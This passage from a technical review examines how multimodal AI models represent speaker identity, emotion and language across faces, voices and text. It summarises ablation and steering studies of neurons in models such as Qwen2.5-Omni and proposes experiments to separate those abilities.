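Anyone who knows which sound the speaker made can identify her perfectly from the neuron's activity. But all the averages are zero, so this neuron contributes nothing to either set of directions, and removing both sets would leave its activity unchanged. A model that relied on this neuron to recognise Anna would also have to recognise the sound, so damage to its processing of speech sounds would impair its recognition of voices.

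Real encoders may contain information of this kind. In *Universal Speech Content Factorization*, Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues (2026) developed a linear transformation of WavLM's activity that suppresses differences between voices while preserving speech sounds. They then tested speaker recognition within each sound, for example by comparing an "s" only with other "s" sounds. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, rose from 21.8 to 36.4 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so some information about the speaker remained. The error rate for sounds barely changed, from 11.6 to 11.4 percent. The remaining speaker information could include individual habits of pronunciation, but the experiment did not separate these from other differences between voices.

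### Recognising the same speaker in another language

People tend to recognise voices better in their native language, which suggests that speaker recognition is not independent of speech content. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) reports that this effect is larger when people have to recognise a voice they have learned than when they only have to tell two unfamiliar voices apart. Some patients with phonagnosia have trouble with only one of these two tasks.

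Models show a similar effect. *Cross-modal Speaker Verification and Recognition* (2020) tested several speaker-recognition methods on English and Urdu, and all did worse in a language they had not been trained on. Elbanna used recordings of ten people who spoke both English and Cantonese. Classifiers trained to identify them in one language were less accurate in the other, and for three major speech encoders the gap was largest in the final layer. Elbanna tested the effect of changing languages, not of having a native language, so the result is not an exact counterpart of the effect in people.

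Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, measured how well training in one language transfers to another. They trained a speech encoder to recognise speakers from 1,000 recordings in one language, then added 1,000 more in either the same language or a different one:

transfer = improvement from the different language ÷ improvement from the same language.

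A score of 1 would mean the language made no difference, and a negative score means the added recordings made recognition worse. Among five languages of Spain and Portugal, only 30 percent of the scores between different languages were positive.

The test recordings in each language came from different people, so differences between speakers could have caused some of the effect. Buitrago and Hernando therefore repeated the test with bilingual people who had recorded themselves in Spanish and one other language. Transfer moved closer to the ideal for Catalan, Galician and Portuguese, but slightly further from it for Basque. Speaker differences explained part of the problem, but language remained the main cause.

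The researchers also averaged each bilingual person's vectors, each of length 1, separately for each language. A person's average moved by 0.43 between Spanish and Galician and by 0.79 between Spanish and Portuguese. With Portuguese, different people's averages also moved in partly the same direction (mean cosine 0.42). In this encoder, the vector that represents a person therefore also reflects the language they are speaking. The size of the movement does not fully explain the transfer scores, because it was similar for Catalan and Basque but their patterns of transfer differed.

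One study's results appear to count against a language effect but are compatible with one. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of the encoder wav2vec 2.0, one trained on each of English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Probes identified speakers no better when the encoder had been trained on the language in the recordings. But each probe was trained and tested on speakers of a single language, so it could succeed even if every speaker's representation would shift when they spoke another language.

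None of these experiments shows that the models use the words to recognise the speaker. Bilingual people may change their pitch or rhythm when they switch languages, so the language effect could come from changes in the sound of the voice. A direct test would remove the information about speech sounds and check whether the language effect disappears.

Gubian and colleagues also found that speech sounds, speakers and lexical tones (the pitch patterns that distinguish words) had largely separate directions in all four encoders. The directions for tones and sounds overlapped most in tests on Thai, where particular tones and sounds also occur together most predictably, and least in Mandarin, where the two are most independent. This is weak evidence because it covers only three tonal languages, but it fits the hypothesis that networks learn separate directions for things that vary independently.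 Anna can say any word, so her voice and her words vary independently, but her voice and her face nearly always occur together. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained on video might represent her voice and face along shared directions.

### Matching a voice to a face

A person's face and voice share some information, even when the person is a stranger. In *Seeing Voices and Hearing Faces*, Nagrani, Albanie and Zisserman (2018) trained a network to match a recorded voice to one of two photographed faces. The network had separate parts for faces and voices, followed by layers that combined them. The researchers tested it on 189 celebrities who were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised their faces and voices as pairs.

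The network chose correctly 81.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 81.3 percent for people. When both faces had the same gender, nationality and broad age group, its accuracy fell to 63.9 percent and people's to 57.1 percent. More than half of the network's advantage over guessing therefore depended on those three characteristics. The rest could come from subtler links between appearance and voice, but Nagrani and colleagues note that the network could also have used clues such as profession, because athletes may give more interviews outdoors.

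The *Face-voice Association across LAnguages and Gender (FLAG) 2027 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) aims in part to stop models from using gender as a substitute for identity. Gender could also confound a damage experiment. If disabling some units made a model confuse Anna's voice with a man's, those units might represent gender rather than Anna's identity.

*Learnable PINs* (2018) describes a network trained to give a person's face and voice similar vectors, so that either can be used to find the other. The name refers to the "person identity nodes" in the traditional theory of how humans recognize people. The network shows that a shared representation is possible, but it was trained directly to produce one, so it does not show that an omni-modal model would develop one by learning to answer questions.

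### Recognition with one input missing

Recent systems recognise people very accurately from either a face or a voice. Farhadipour, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition*, trained a system to identify 1,251 celebrities. It was 99.90 percent accurate with both inputs, 99.28 percent with the voice features set to zero, and 98.51 percent with the face features set to zero.

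Like silencing a clip or blacking out its frames, this shows only that each input is sufficient on its own, because the parts of the system that combine the inputs remained intact. The designers had also prepared the system for missing inputs by sometimes setting features to zero during training and by adding a component that estimates how reliable each input is. After the researchers had removed three other components from a related version that also used body movement, removing the reliability component as well lowered face-only accuracy from 94.2 to 87.7 percent.

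*Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions* (2026) distinguishes between withholding an input when a trained model identifies someone and withholding it during training. The first tests which inputs can reach an existing representation of a person, and the second tests which inputs help form it.

A language model can also use a voice to label a speaker, as it would use a name. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), researchers used a separate network to convert voices into vectors, then gave the vectors to a text model whose weights they did not change. The model judged whether two voices belonged to the same person with 97 to 98 percent accuracy. On questions about conversations, such as what the same speaker said later, it scored 70.4 percent, close to the 71.9 percent it achieved with written speaker labels. Its performance fell nearly to chance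 when the researchers gave every turn the same voice vector, so the model was using the vectors to keep track of speakers.

### The missing test of identity across modalities

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have disabled the units an omni-modal model uses to recognise individual faces and then tested its recognition of the same people's voices, or the reverse. Topo-Omni's face and voice regions do not fill this gap, because the localizers that found them did not compare individual people. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer between faces and voices for emotion rather than identity.

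*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes neurons that respond to the same concept in sound and in text, including a speaker's gender. In Qwen2.5-Omni, disabling 1,255 of the gender neurons impaired recognition of gender from a voice, whereas disabling far more did not impair unrelated tasks. This is evidence that recognising a characteristic of a speaker can depend on neurons shared with text. However, gender does not identify an individual speaker, and the experiment did not involve faces.

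*Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies individual people, but only through their pictures and names. The researchers replaced either the picture or the name in a question to LLaVA-1.5-7B, then restored the original activity of selected components to see which ones brought back the right answer. LLaVA does not accept sound, so this experiment could not test whether the same components would process a voice.

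Testing a model like Qwen2.5-Omni would require disabling units in the decoder, since damage to the vision encoder cannot affect recognition from sound alone. The people it has to recognize should be of the same gender and similar age, so that it cannot tell them apart by those traits.

Suppose the model can name Anna and Beth from either a photograph or a recording, and disabling its face-identity units stops it from doing both. The units might represent each person, or they might only help produce the names. The researcher could play two recordings and ask whether the speaker is the same, which requires no name. If the model still answers correctly, it can still distinguish the voices, and the damage more likely affected its knowledge of whose voices they are or its ability to produce the names. If it fails but still understands the words, the units probably contribute to recognizing voices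 as well as faces.

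## Emotion recognised from faces and from voices

Researchers have run the transfer test for emotion but not yet for identity. Zhao and colleagues found what they call emotion-sensitive neurons. They disabled the neurons that respond to emotion in faces while the model processed voices, and also did the reverse.

They tested Gemma-4-12B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on anger, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral state. The faces were photographs from AffectNet, and the voices came from a collection of podcast recordings. For each emotion, they took 100 faces and 100 recordings that the model had classified correctly. They used the margin score to select the top 0.5 percent of decoder neurons for faces and, separately, for voices. They then tested the model on 300 other faces and 150 other recordings per emotion, either setting the selected neurons to zero or multiplying their activity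 by 1.5. Five random sets of the same number of neurons served as controls.

### Testing each set of neurons on its own task

Zhao and colleagues first disabled the face neurons during the face task and the voice neurons during the voice task. The table gives the normal accuracy and the changes in percentage points. "Matched emotion" is the effect of disabling an emotion's neurons on recognition of that same emotion, such as anger neurons on angry faces, averaged over all five emotions.

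| Model | Task | Normal accuracy (%) | Matched emotion | Other emotions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | Faces | 60.47 | −25.80 | +2.53 | −0.28 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Faces | 64.00 | −10.33 | +0.83 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Faces | 48.60 | −10.40 | +0.25 | −1.07 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Voices | 35.87 | −14.94 | +1.36 | −0.40 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Voices | 27.47 | −5.34 | +1.66 | −0.46 |
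| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Voices | 36.93 | −11.73 | +1.74 | +0.06 |

In every case the model became worse at the matched emotion and slightly better at the others, while the same intervention on random neurons made little difference. Strengthening the matched neurons had the opposite effect. In Gemma, it raised accuracy on the matched facial emotion by 16.46 points and lowered accuracy on the others by 4.55. The neurons for the neutral state had less specific effects, perhaps because a model recognises a neutral face partly by the absence of other emotions.

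Gemma's larger losses may come from its lack of encoders. Its decoder must do the early processing that encoders do in the other two models, and some of the disabled neurons may be involved in that processing.

### Moving the neurons between faces and voices

The face and voice neurons for the same emotion overlapped more than those for different emotions, which often barely overlapped. The overlap was clearest for anger, happiness and sadness in Gemma, for sadness in MiniCPM, and for happiness and sadness in Qwen. Even so, most neurons in each set were not in the other.

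The effects transferred much more than the small overlap might suggest. Disabling Gemma's voice neurons lowered its accuracy on the matched facial emotion by 18.07 points, compared with 25.80 for its face neurons. The share of the loss that transferred is therefore

share = loss from the other modality's neurons ÷ loss from the task's own neurons = 18.07 ÷ 25.80 = 70%.

| Model | Loss on faces from voice neurons | Share of the loss from face neurons | Loss on voices from face neurons | Share of the loss from voice neurons |
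|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 18.07 | 70% | 8.54 | 57% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 5.33 | 52% | 4.14 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.20 | 69% | 7.33 | 62% |

In these transfer tests, accuracy on the other emotions changed by about 1 point or less. If the losses are measured relative to those changes, the shares range from 45 to 70 percent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models partly share their processing of emotion in faces and voices.

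A share of 70 percent does not mean that 70 percent of the neurons serve both tasks. The few neurons in both sets may be unusually influential. Or a neuron in the top 0.5 percent for voices might narrowly miss that cutoff for faces but still matter for recognising emotion in faces. Disabling only the neurons in both sets, and then only those unique to one, would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues did not try this.

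Two directions can also have similar effects when their cosine similarity is low. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, derived one direction for each emotion from stories and another from photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes pictures and text, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.25. But when the researchers added either one to the model's vectors for a face picture, the log-probability of the matching emotion rose by similar amounts, 4.77 for the story direction and 4.96 for the face direction. Either increase multiplies a small probability by more than 100. This is possible if, for example, each direction has a component of 0.5 along a common direction and their remaining components are unrelated. Their cosine similarity would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but both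 would move the model's vectors equally far along the common direction.

The modalities may also share something broader than five separate emotions. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, a probe trained on sounds recognised the emotion of texts with an accuracy of 0.558. This fell to 0.176, slightly below chance, when the researchers removed the directions for how pleasant and how excited an emotion is. A second model showed this pattern only partly, and the test did not cover transfer from voices to faces. But some of the transfer that Zhao and colleagues found could have a similar basis. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and excited, so neurons for angry voices might affect fearful faces more than happy ones, and an average over all the other emotions would hide this.

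### Do the neurons recognise an emotion or choose an answer?

Face and voice neurons could also affect each other's tasks because both help the model choose the answer "anger". If so, the model might recognise anger in faces and voices separately and use the same neurons only once it starts to compare the options. Most of the neurons are in the middle and late layers, which fits this explanation. Zhao and colleagues accept that some of the late ones may help choose an answer.

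The researchers give three reasons to doubt that the neurons merely represent answer words. They shuffled the answer options, they told the model to reply with only a letter, and the neurons identified from faces had matching effects to those identified from voices, even though the tasks and datasets were different. But shuffling rules out only neurons tied to a letter or a position in the list. The matching effects don't count against the objection either, because a neuron that favours the answer "anger" would affect both tasks in the same way.

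A model that replies with a letter also goes through a stage of choosing between the options. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied two text models answering four-option science questions. Immediately after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. When they reassigned the letters, the probe still identified the chosen option but not its new letter. The letter became readable only near the answer, so these models chose an option first and found its letter afterwards. The neurons Zhao and colleagues studied could contribute to the choice of option by helping the model judge whether "anger" fits the picture.

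The steering results also leave open the possibility that the neurons simply favour an answer. For every 100 faces of each emotion, strengthening Gemma's face neurons produced about 16 more correct answers for the matched emotion and about 18 fewer for the other four combined. Its overall accuracy fell by (4 × 4.55 − 16.46) ÷ 5 = 0.35 points. In all 12 steering tests, including those that moved neurons between modalities, overall accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The model chose the target emotion more often but didn't get better at telling emotions apart. A real anger detector could also have this effect if it fired weakly for other faces.

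MiniCPM's results on voices are the hardest to interpret because its normal accuracy is close to guessing. Its accuracy on a single emotion can still fall well below the 20 percent expected from guessing, since a model that never answers "anger" scores zero on angry voices. Disabling its voice neurons lowered accuracy by 5.34 points on the matched emotion but raised it by 1.66 on each of the other four, so overall accuracy rose by (4 × 1.66 − 5.34) ÷ 5 = 0.26 points. The neurons evidently influenced which emotion the model named, but disabling them did not reduce its overall accuracy. The transfer share of 78 percent is also imprecise, because with 750 recordings each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is large compared with losses of 4.14 and 5.34.

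An audio experiment that altered only the part of the input before the question provides better evidence. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues selected neurons that were more active both for recordings of an emotion and for typed descriptions of it, such as "The speaker feels angry". Each recording came before the question, and each vector in the decoder can draw only on what precedes it, so the vectors for the sound could not yet contain a choice between the options. Disabling the neurons only at the positions of the sound still impaired Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's recognition of emotion before its performance on other tasks, so at least some of these neurons do more than help select an answer. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' transfer tests with the neurons disabled only at the positions of the picture or sound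 would show whether the same is true of neurons shared by faces and voices.

But such neurons can also determine the answer when there is nothing to recognise. Lin and colleagues gave the same model silent recordings and steered its happiness neurons in a direction calculated from text. At the strongest settings, the model answered "happy" every time, compared with 20 percent of the time without steering and at most 45 percent when they steered random neurons instead.

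### Other recordings and other languages

The face and voice tests differed in collection as well as modality, and a change of collection alone can change which neurons matter. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman earlier tested three audio models on acted conversations, scenes from *Friends* and podcasts. In all three models, disabling the neurons with the highest margin scores mainly impaired recognition of the matched emotion. Disabling neurons found in one collection generally impaired recognition of the same emotion in another, but the strength of the effect varied between pairs of collections, and the neutral neurons transferred least reliably.

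A transfer share of 70 percent is hard to judge without a comparison within one modality. If neurons found with one collection of voices kept only 75 percent of their effect on a second collection, keeping 70 percent on faces would suggest almost complete sharing between voices and faces. If they kept all of their effect on the second collection, the 30 percent lost on faces would more likely reflect a real difference between faces and voices. Zhao and colleagues did not test transfer between two collections of faces or two collections of voices in their three omni-modal models.

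The neurons' locations are uncertain too. In the earlier work, the audio models' emotion neurons clustered in the first layer, in layers 6 to 8 and in layers 19 to 22, with few in layers 15 to 18. Zhao and colleagues later studied one of the same models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with the same podcast collection and scoring method, but found few emotion neurons in the early layers and more in a band near the middle. They used a partly different set of emotions, which may have changed which neurons were selected. The locations matter for the answer-choice objection because neurons in the first layers are unlikely to be involved in choosing an answer.

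Changing the language has a similar effect to changing the collection. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected emotion neurons in four audio models, separately for each of eight languages, including English, Mandarin, Amharic and Urdu. The Jaccard overlap between the neurons selected for two languages was mostly below 0.10 and never much above 0.15. This is far more than the 0.0025 expected by chance, but most of the neurons still differed.

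They then tested the neurons on French, German, Persian and Russian, which they had not used for selection. They measured how much worse the models recognised an emotion without its own neurons than without other emotions' neurons. This gap was between 5.6 and 12.8 points for neurons found with English, depending on the model, and at most 3.6 points for neurons found with Moroccan Arabic. Selecting neurons that scored well and consistently across all eight selection languages increased the gap to between 7.9 and 19.3 points. In each model this was larger than the gap for neurons found with any single language, although the improvement was negligible in MiniCPM.

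By another measure, the share of emotion-related variation in the firing of the highest-scoring neurons that was common to all the languages ranged from 30 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 59 percent in MiniCPM. But the speech for each language came from a single collection, and some collections contained acted emotion while others contained natural speech. Activity patterns were at least as similar between collections of the same type as between related languages, so some of the apparent differences between languages may be differences between acted and natural speech.

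Both results suggest that the test with faces could be improved by selecting neurons using several collections of faces and several of voices. Those neurons would be less likely to reflect lighting, microphones or acting style. If face and voice neurons selected this way transferred better, that would suggest the original test underestimated how much the two tasks share.

### Emotion compared with other abilities

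Zhao and colleagues tested only emotions, so their results distinguish anger neurons from sadness neurons but don't establish whether these neurons are specific to emotion. The same neurons might also help the model recognise a speaker or understand words. Three other experiments included at least one task that didn't involve emotion.

Lin and colleagues disabled growing numbers of their emotion neurons until accuracy fell by more than a tenth of its normal value. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this took 1,618 neurons for emotion and 71,812 for the average of three other tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, the language spoken and animal sounds. In Audio Flamingo 3, it took 5,862 and 180,203. The gap was smaller in DeSTA2.5-Audio, at 10,336 and 26,763. The average could hide some damage to one of the three tasks, such as recognising gender. None of the tasks required the model to recognise an individual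 or report what someone said.

Xing and colleagues made a similar comparison for faces. In Qwen3-VL-8B, adding an emotion direction to a picture's vectors changed the model's answer about emotion for 47 percent of the pictures, but its answer about gender for only 2 percent. The emotion direction therefore did not disrupt all of the model's answers about a face. However, the model's confidence may have been much higher for gender, in which case changing that answer would have required a larger change to the vectors. Gender is also much easier to recognise than identity.

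The third experiment measured emotion and words under the same intervention, but in speech the models produced rather than heard. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, asked models to repeat a neutral sentence in a given emotion. When they doubled the activity of the emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the speech matched the requested emotion about 4 percentage points more often. The word error rate, which compares the model's words with the original sentence, rose from 19.00 to 29.65 percent, whereas the same change to random neurons raised it to 22.54 percent. Tripling the activity strengthened the emotion further but raised the word error rate to 203.65 percent, or about two errors for every word in the original. Gentler steering barely affected the words but also changed the emotion less.

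These neurons therefore also influence the words, at least when their activity is far above normal. Their effect also depended on the speaker. Amplifying the anger neurons worked well even for speakers whose recordings the researchers had not used to select the neurons, whereas amplifying the happiness neurons had almost no effect for such speakers. The method may have selected some neurons that respond to how particular people sound when happy. Neither result shows how disabling the neurons would affect speech recognition or speaker recognition.

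### An experiment with three tasks

A stronger test would measure emotion, identity and speech content after each ablation, using the same people and sentences. The recordings that Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues used are a good example to follow, because every speaker says the same 350 sentences in each of five emotions. Videos made the same way would let the researcher vary the person, the emotion and the words independently. For still pictures, the researcher could edit the expressions. *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this by making an expression neutral, and used four face recognition systems to check that the edited face still resembled the same person.

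The researcher would select one set of neurons for each of five abilities: recognising emotion from faces, emotion from voices, identity from faces, identity from voices, and speech content from voices. They should base the selection only on activity at the positions of the picture or sound, and place the question after it. They would then disable each set and repeat all the tasks with people and sentences not used to select the neurons.

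As well as asking the model to name an emotion, the researcher could show it two faces or play it two recordings and ask whether the emotion is the same. The questions "Is this the same person?" and "Is this the same sentence?" would test the other two abilities. All three questions are answered "yes" or "no", so damage to answering in general should impair performance on all of them. Neurons that favour the word "anger" should not favour either answer. The table shows the expected effects of disabling neurons selected for angry faces, depending on what those neurons do.

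| What the neurons do | Name anger in a face | Name anger in a voice | Same emotion? (two faces) | Same person? (two faces) | Same sentence? (two recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise anger only in faces | Worse | Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Process faces in general | Worse | Unchanged | Worse | Worse | Unchanged |
| Represent anger from any source | Worse | Worse | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged |
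| Favour the answer "anger" | Worse | Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Help with any question | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The third and fourth rows differ only in the question about two faces, so an experiment in which the model only names an emotion cannot distinguish them. The question about two faces would not distinguish them either if the model compared the faces by first naming each emotion internally. The researcher could check this by placing both faces before the question and disabling the neurons only at the positions of the pictures.

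The model should also score similarly on the tasks before any neurons are disabled, and well above chance to avoid floor effects. In the identity task, the expression should match in some pairs of pictures and differ in others. If disabling the anger neurons impaired recognition only when Anna was angry in one picture and calm in the other, the neurons would probably be helping the model adjust for her expression rather than identify her face.

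Finally, the researcher should disable the identity neurons and the speech-content neurons, then repeat the emotion tasks. If disabling the emotion neurons spared identity recognition and disabling the identity neurons spared emotion recognition, the model would show a double dissociation between the two abilities. The researcher could also check whether this separation held for both faces and voices or only one of them.

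## Text: typed words, spoken words and words in images

Language can reach a model's decoder by three routes. The tokenizer turns a typed word into one or a few vectors, which are the same every time. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the audio encoder turns half a second of speech into about 12 vectors, which also carry traces of the speaker's voice. A printed word arrives as part of an image. If it is 140 pixels wide and 28 high, it covers at least five vectors from the vision encoder, which vary with the font, colour and lighting. A model that understands "train" in all three forms may convert them into one representation early on, or may process them separately until it chooses an answer.

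### Comparing sounds with descriptions of them

The decoders of most audio models learned from text before they received any sound. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* tests whether such a decoder recognises a sound with the same neurons that respond to a description of it. The experiment covers emotion, gender, eight spoken languages and the sounds of nine animals.

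Lin and colleagues gave three audio models 500 recordings for each task. Separately, they gave the models five typed descriptions of each label, such as "This is the sound of a dog." They averaged each neuron's activity over the positions of the sound or the description, and then over all the examples with the same label. A neuron's score for a label is

distinctiveness = average activity for the label − average activity for the task's other labels.

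They ranked the decoder's neurons by this score, once for sound and once for text, and kept the top 100 or 200 from each ranking. They called neurons that appeared in both sets "cross-modal concept neurons".

Other researchers have compared sound and text by the cosine similarity of entire vectors. An invented example shows how this can hide a match.

| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
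| Barking | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Meowing | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Description of a dog | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Description of a cat | 100 | 0 | 2 |

Barking has a cosine similarity of 0.99995 with the description of a dog and 0.99935 with the description of a cat. These are almost equal because neuron A is highly active for everything. Distinctiveness subtracts A's constant activity, so neuron B stands out for both barking and the description of a dog.

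The real models behaved similarly. Lin and colleagues compared every sound label with every text label and calculated what percentage of the variation in similarity came from whether the labels matched. The table gives this percentage for cosine similarity and for the overlap between the selected neurons.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni: cosine | Qwen2.5-Omni: neurons | DeSTA2.5-Audio: cosine | DeSTA2.5-Audio: neurons | Audio Flamingo 3: cosine | Audio Flamingo 3: neurons |
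|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 8.74 | 70.08 | 0.07 | 9.22 | 9.69 | 67.05 |
| Emotion | 0.88 | 25.04 | 1.58 | 52.03 | 1.05 | 45.46 |
| Gender | 0.16 | 76.04 | 1.85 | 91.69 | under 0.01 | 68.57 |
| Spoken language | 0.23 | 55.08 | 0.06 | 9.73 | 0.38 | 59.30 |

Matching labels shared significantly more neurons than mismatched ones in all nine combinations of model and task that the researchers could test. (Gender has only two labels, too few for the test.)

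However, many of the shared neurons are not specific to one label. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, the Jaccard overlap was 0.174 when the voice and the description expressed the same emotion and 0.113 when they expressed different ones. Random sets would overlap by about 0.0001, so even the mismatched sets shared about 1,000 times as many neurons as chance predicts, perhaps because some neurons respond to emotion in general. The animal neurons were more specific, with overlaps of 0.245 for matching animals and 0.093 for different ones.

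The descriptions contained the emotion label, so the neurons might have represented the word "angry" rather than anger. Lin and colleagues replaced the emotion words with synonyms, such as "furious", and selected the neurons again. The new and old sets overlapped by about 0.52 for the same emotion and by 0.04 to 0.05 for different emotions. Disabling the new sets did almost as much damage as disabling the old ones, so the particular word mattered little.

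### Changing what a model hears

If sound and text share these neurons, a change calculated from text alone should alter what a model hears. Suppose the recording is of a cat and the target answer is "dog". Lin and colleagues changed each of the shared dog neurons as follows:

new activity = old activity + λ × (average for descriptions of a dog − average for descriptions of a cat).

In the invented example, neuron B would rise from 0 to 2 when λ is 1. The researchers tried six values of λ, from 0.5 to 5, and made the same change to five random sets of neurons.

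Steering the shared neurons produced the target answer significantly more often than steering random ones in 42 of 72 model-label combinations. It worked for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Emotions were the easiest to steer, with success in 13 of 15 combinations, compared with 12 of 27 for animal sounds.

Part of the effect came from changing how the model processed the question. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion neurons only at the positions of the sound, the advantage over random neurons fell to between 54 and 82 percent of its earlier size. The neurons' location in the layers does not explain their effect. Between 48 and 73 percent of the neurons for each emotion were in the last quarter of the layers, where they could easily influence the choice of answer, but random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer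 were no more effective than the original random sets.

### Disabling the shared neurons, and a model with a transcript

Lin and colleagues ran the same ablation for the other three tasks as for emotion. When they disabled the neurons for one task, that task lost more than a tenth of its accuracy before the average of the other three did in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. In Qwen2.5-Omni, recognition of spoken languages fell that far with 3,817 language neurons disabled, while the average of the other tasks did so only at 107,461.

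Nine of the ten results held up in at least 90 percent of random resamplings of the test questions. The exception, gender in Audio Flamingo 3, held up in 39 percent. Disabling an equal number of neurons chosen for their response to sound alone harmed recognition about as much as disabling the shared neurons, so recognition depends on the shared neurons but not only on them.

Both failures were in DeSTA2.5-Audio, for animal sounds and spoken languages. Unlike the other models, it gives its decoder a Whisper transcript of any speech it detects. If someone speaks French, the decoder also receives French text and can identify the language from the text even when its neurons for French speech no longer work. The transcript should also make steering harder, because a model steered towards "German" still receives French text. Steering worked for only one of the eight languages.

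To check this explanation, the researchers produced the transcripts themselves. Every recording in the language task had a transcript, and in at least 83 percent of these transcripts the script or common words revealed the right language. But 94 percent of the animal recordings had an empty transcript, and only about 1 percent of the transcripts named the right animal or revealed it with a word such as "Woof!" The transcript therefore can't explain the weak results for animals. DeSTA2.5-Audio also has a different decoder from the other two models, and its developers left that decoder unchanged when they added sound. Either difference could be responsible, but three models are too few to tell.

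### The same language, spoken and written

The text in those four tasks described the sound instead of transcribing it, and none of the tasks required a model to understand what someone said. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) compared spoken and written versions of the same sentences. It mainly studied SeamlessM4T v2, a translation model with separate encoders for speech and text and one decoder that writes the translation.

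The researchers used 1,000 sentences in each of German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese, and generated all the speech in one synthetic voice so that differences between speakers could not affect the results. The model translated everything into English, so a neuron that responded differently to German must have been responding to the language of the input. For each language, they selected the 1,000 decoder neurons that best distinguished it from the other four, once using speech and once using text.

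They then took one modality's neurons for a language and calculated what share also appeared among the other modality's neurons for any of the five languages. The share was 5 to 7 percent in SeamlessM4T and 45 to 47 percent in Qwen2-Audio, depending on how much of the translation the model had written. Random neurons from the same components gave about 15 percent in both models. This suggests that SeamlessM4T's neurons for spoken and written languages are unusually separate, though the comparison is rough because the real sets for different languages may overlap one another more than random sets do.

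The difference may come from training. Qwen2-Audio's audio encoder began as Whisper, which had learned to transcribe speech, so its output may already have resembled text. SeamlessM4T's speech encoder first learned from speech alone. Nakai and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and the models differ in many other ways.

In the earlier experiment on contradictory facts, Qwen2-Audio's components for written and spoken sentences hardly overlapped when measured at the positions of the sentences themselves, but overlapped much more when measured while the model was writing. Nakai and colleagues also measured neurons while it was writing, so their result does not seem to conflict with that experiment.

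Nakai and colleagues also looked for neurons that control which language SeamlessM4T writes. They selected the neurons while the model transcribed speech, then set them to values typical of a different language. When the model transcribed German speech with these neurons set for Chinese, 86 percent of the output was in Chinese or Japanese characters. When it repeated typed German with the same neurons set for Chinese, the share was 32 percent. Averaged over all the language pairs, the figures were 81 percent for speech and 40 percent for typed text, while changing random neurons had almost no effect.

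Neurons selected using speech also affected a task with typed text, but about half as strongly. Both tasks end with the model writing a sentence, so this is evidence of a shared system for producing language, not for understanding it. The researchers did not select neurons using typed text and test them on speech. The intervention was also disruptive, and half of the altered transcriptions in a sample they checked by hand degenerated into repetition.

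### One format for the answer

A model can represent two kinds of input separately and still represent the answer in a common format. Cho and Park showed this with recordings and images rather than speech and typed text. They took questions that a model answered identically from a recording and from an image, and shifted its activity along the directions that represent the answer. When they shifted the activity for only one of the two inputs, the answers differed for 77 to 100 percent of the questions, compared with 5 to 25 percent when they shifted both in the same way. The same shift therefore usually had the same effect on the answer, whether the input was a sound or a picture.

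These directions represent something quite narrow, the letter that the model is about to choose. When Cho and Park assigned the answers to different letters, the directions indicated the model's new letter 94.8 to 98.9 percent of the time. A model could recognise a church bell by sight and by sound in entirely separate ways and still use the same directions to write "B".

### Printed words and simulated dyslexia

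Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty with reading that does not come from low intelligence or poor schooling. People with dyslexia often have reduced activity in the visual word form area, a brain region that responds to written words. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate this in Qwen2-VL-72B, a model that accepts pictures and text.

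The researchers compared each unit's responses to pictures of words with its responses to scrambled words and line drawings of faces and objects. They then set more and more of the decoder's most word-selective units to zero until the model scored below 65 percent on a reading test used to screen for dyslexia, which involves judging whether a string of letters is a real word. The score fell below this threshold when they had zeroed 6.89 percent of the units they considered. Because they had used the model's test scores to decide when to stop, they measured the final damage on 100 different strings.

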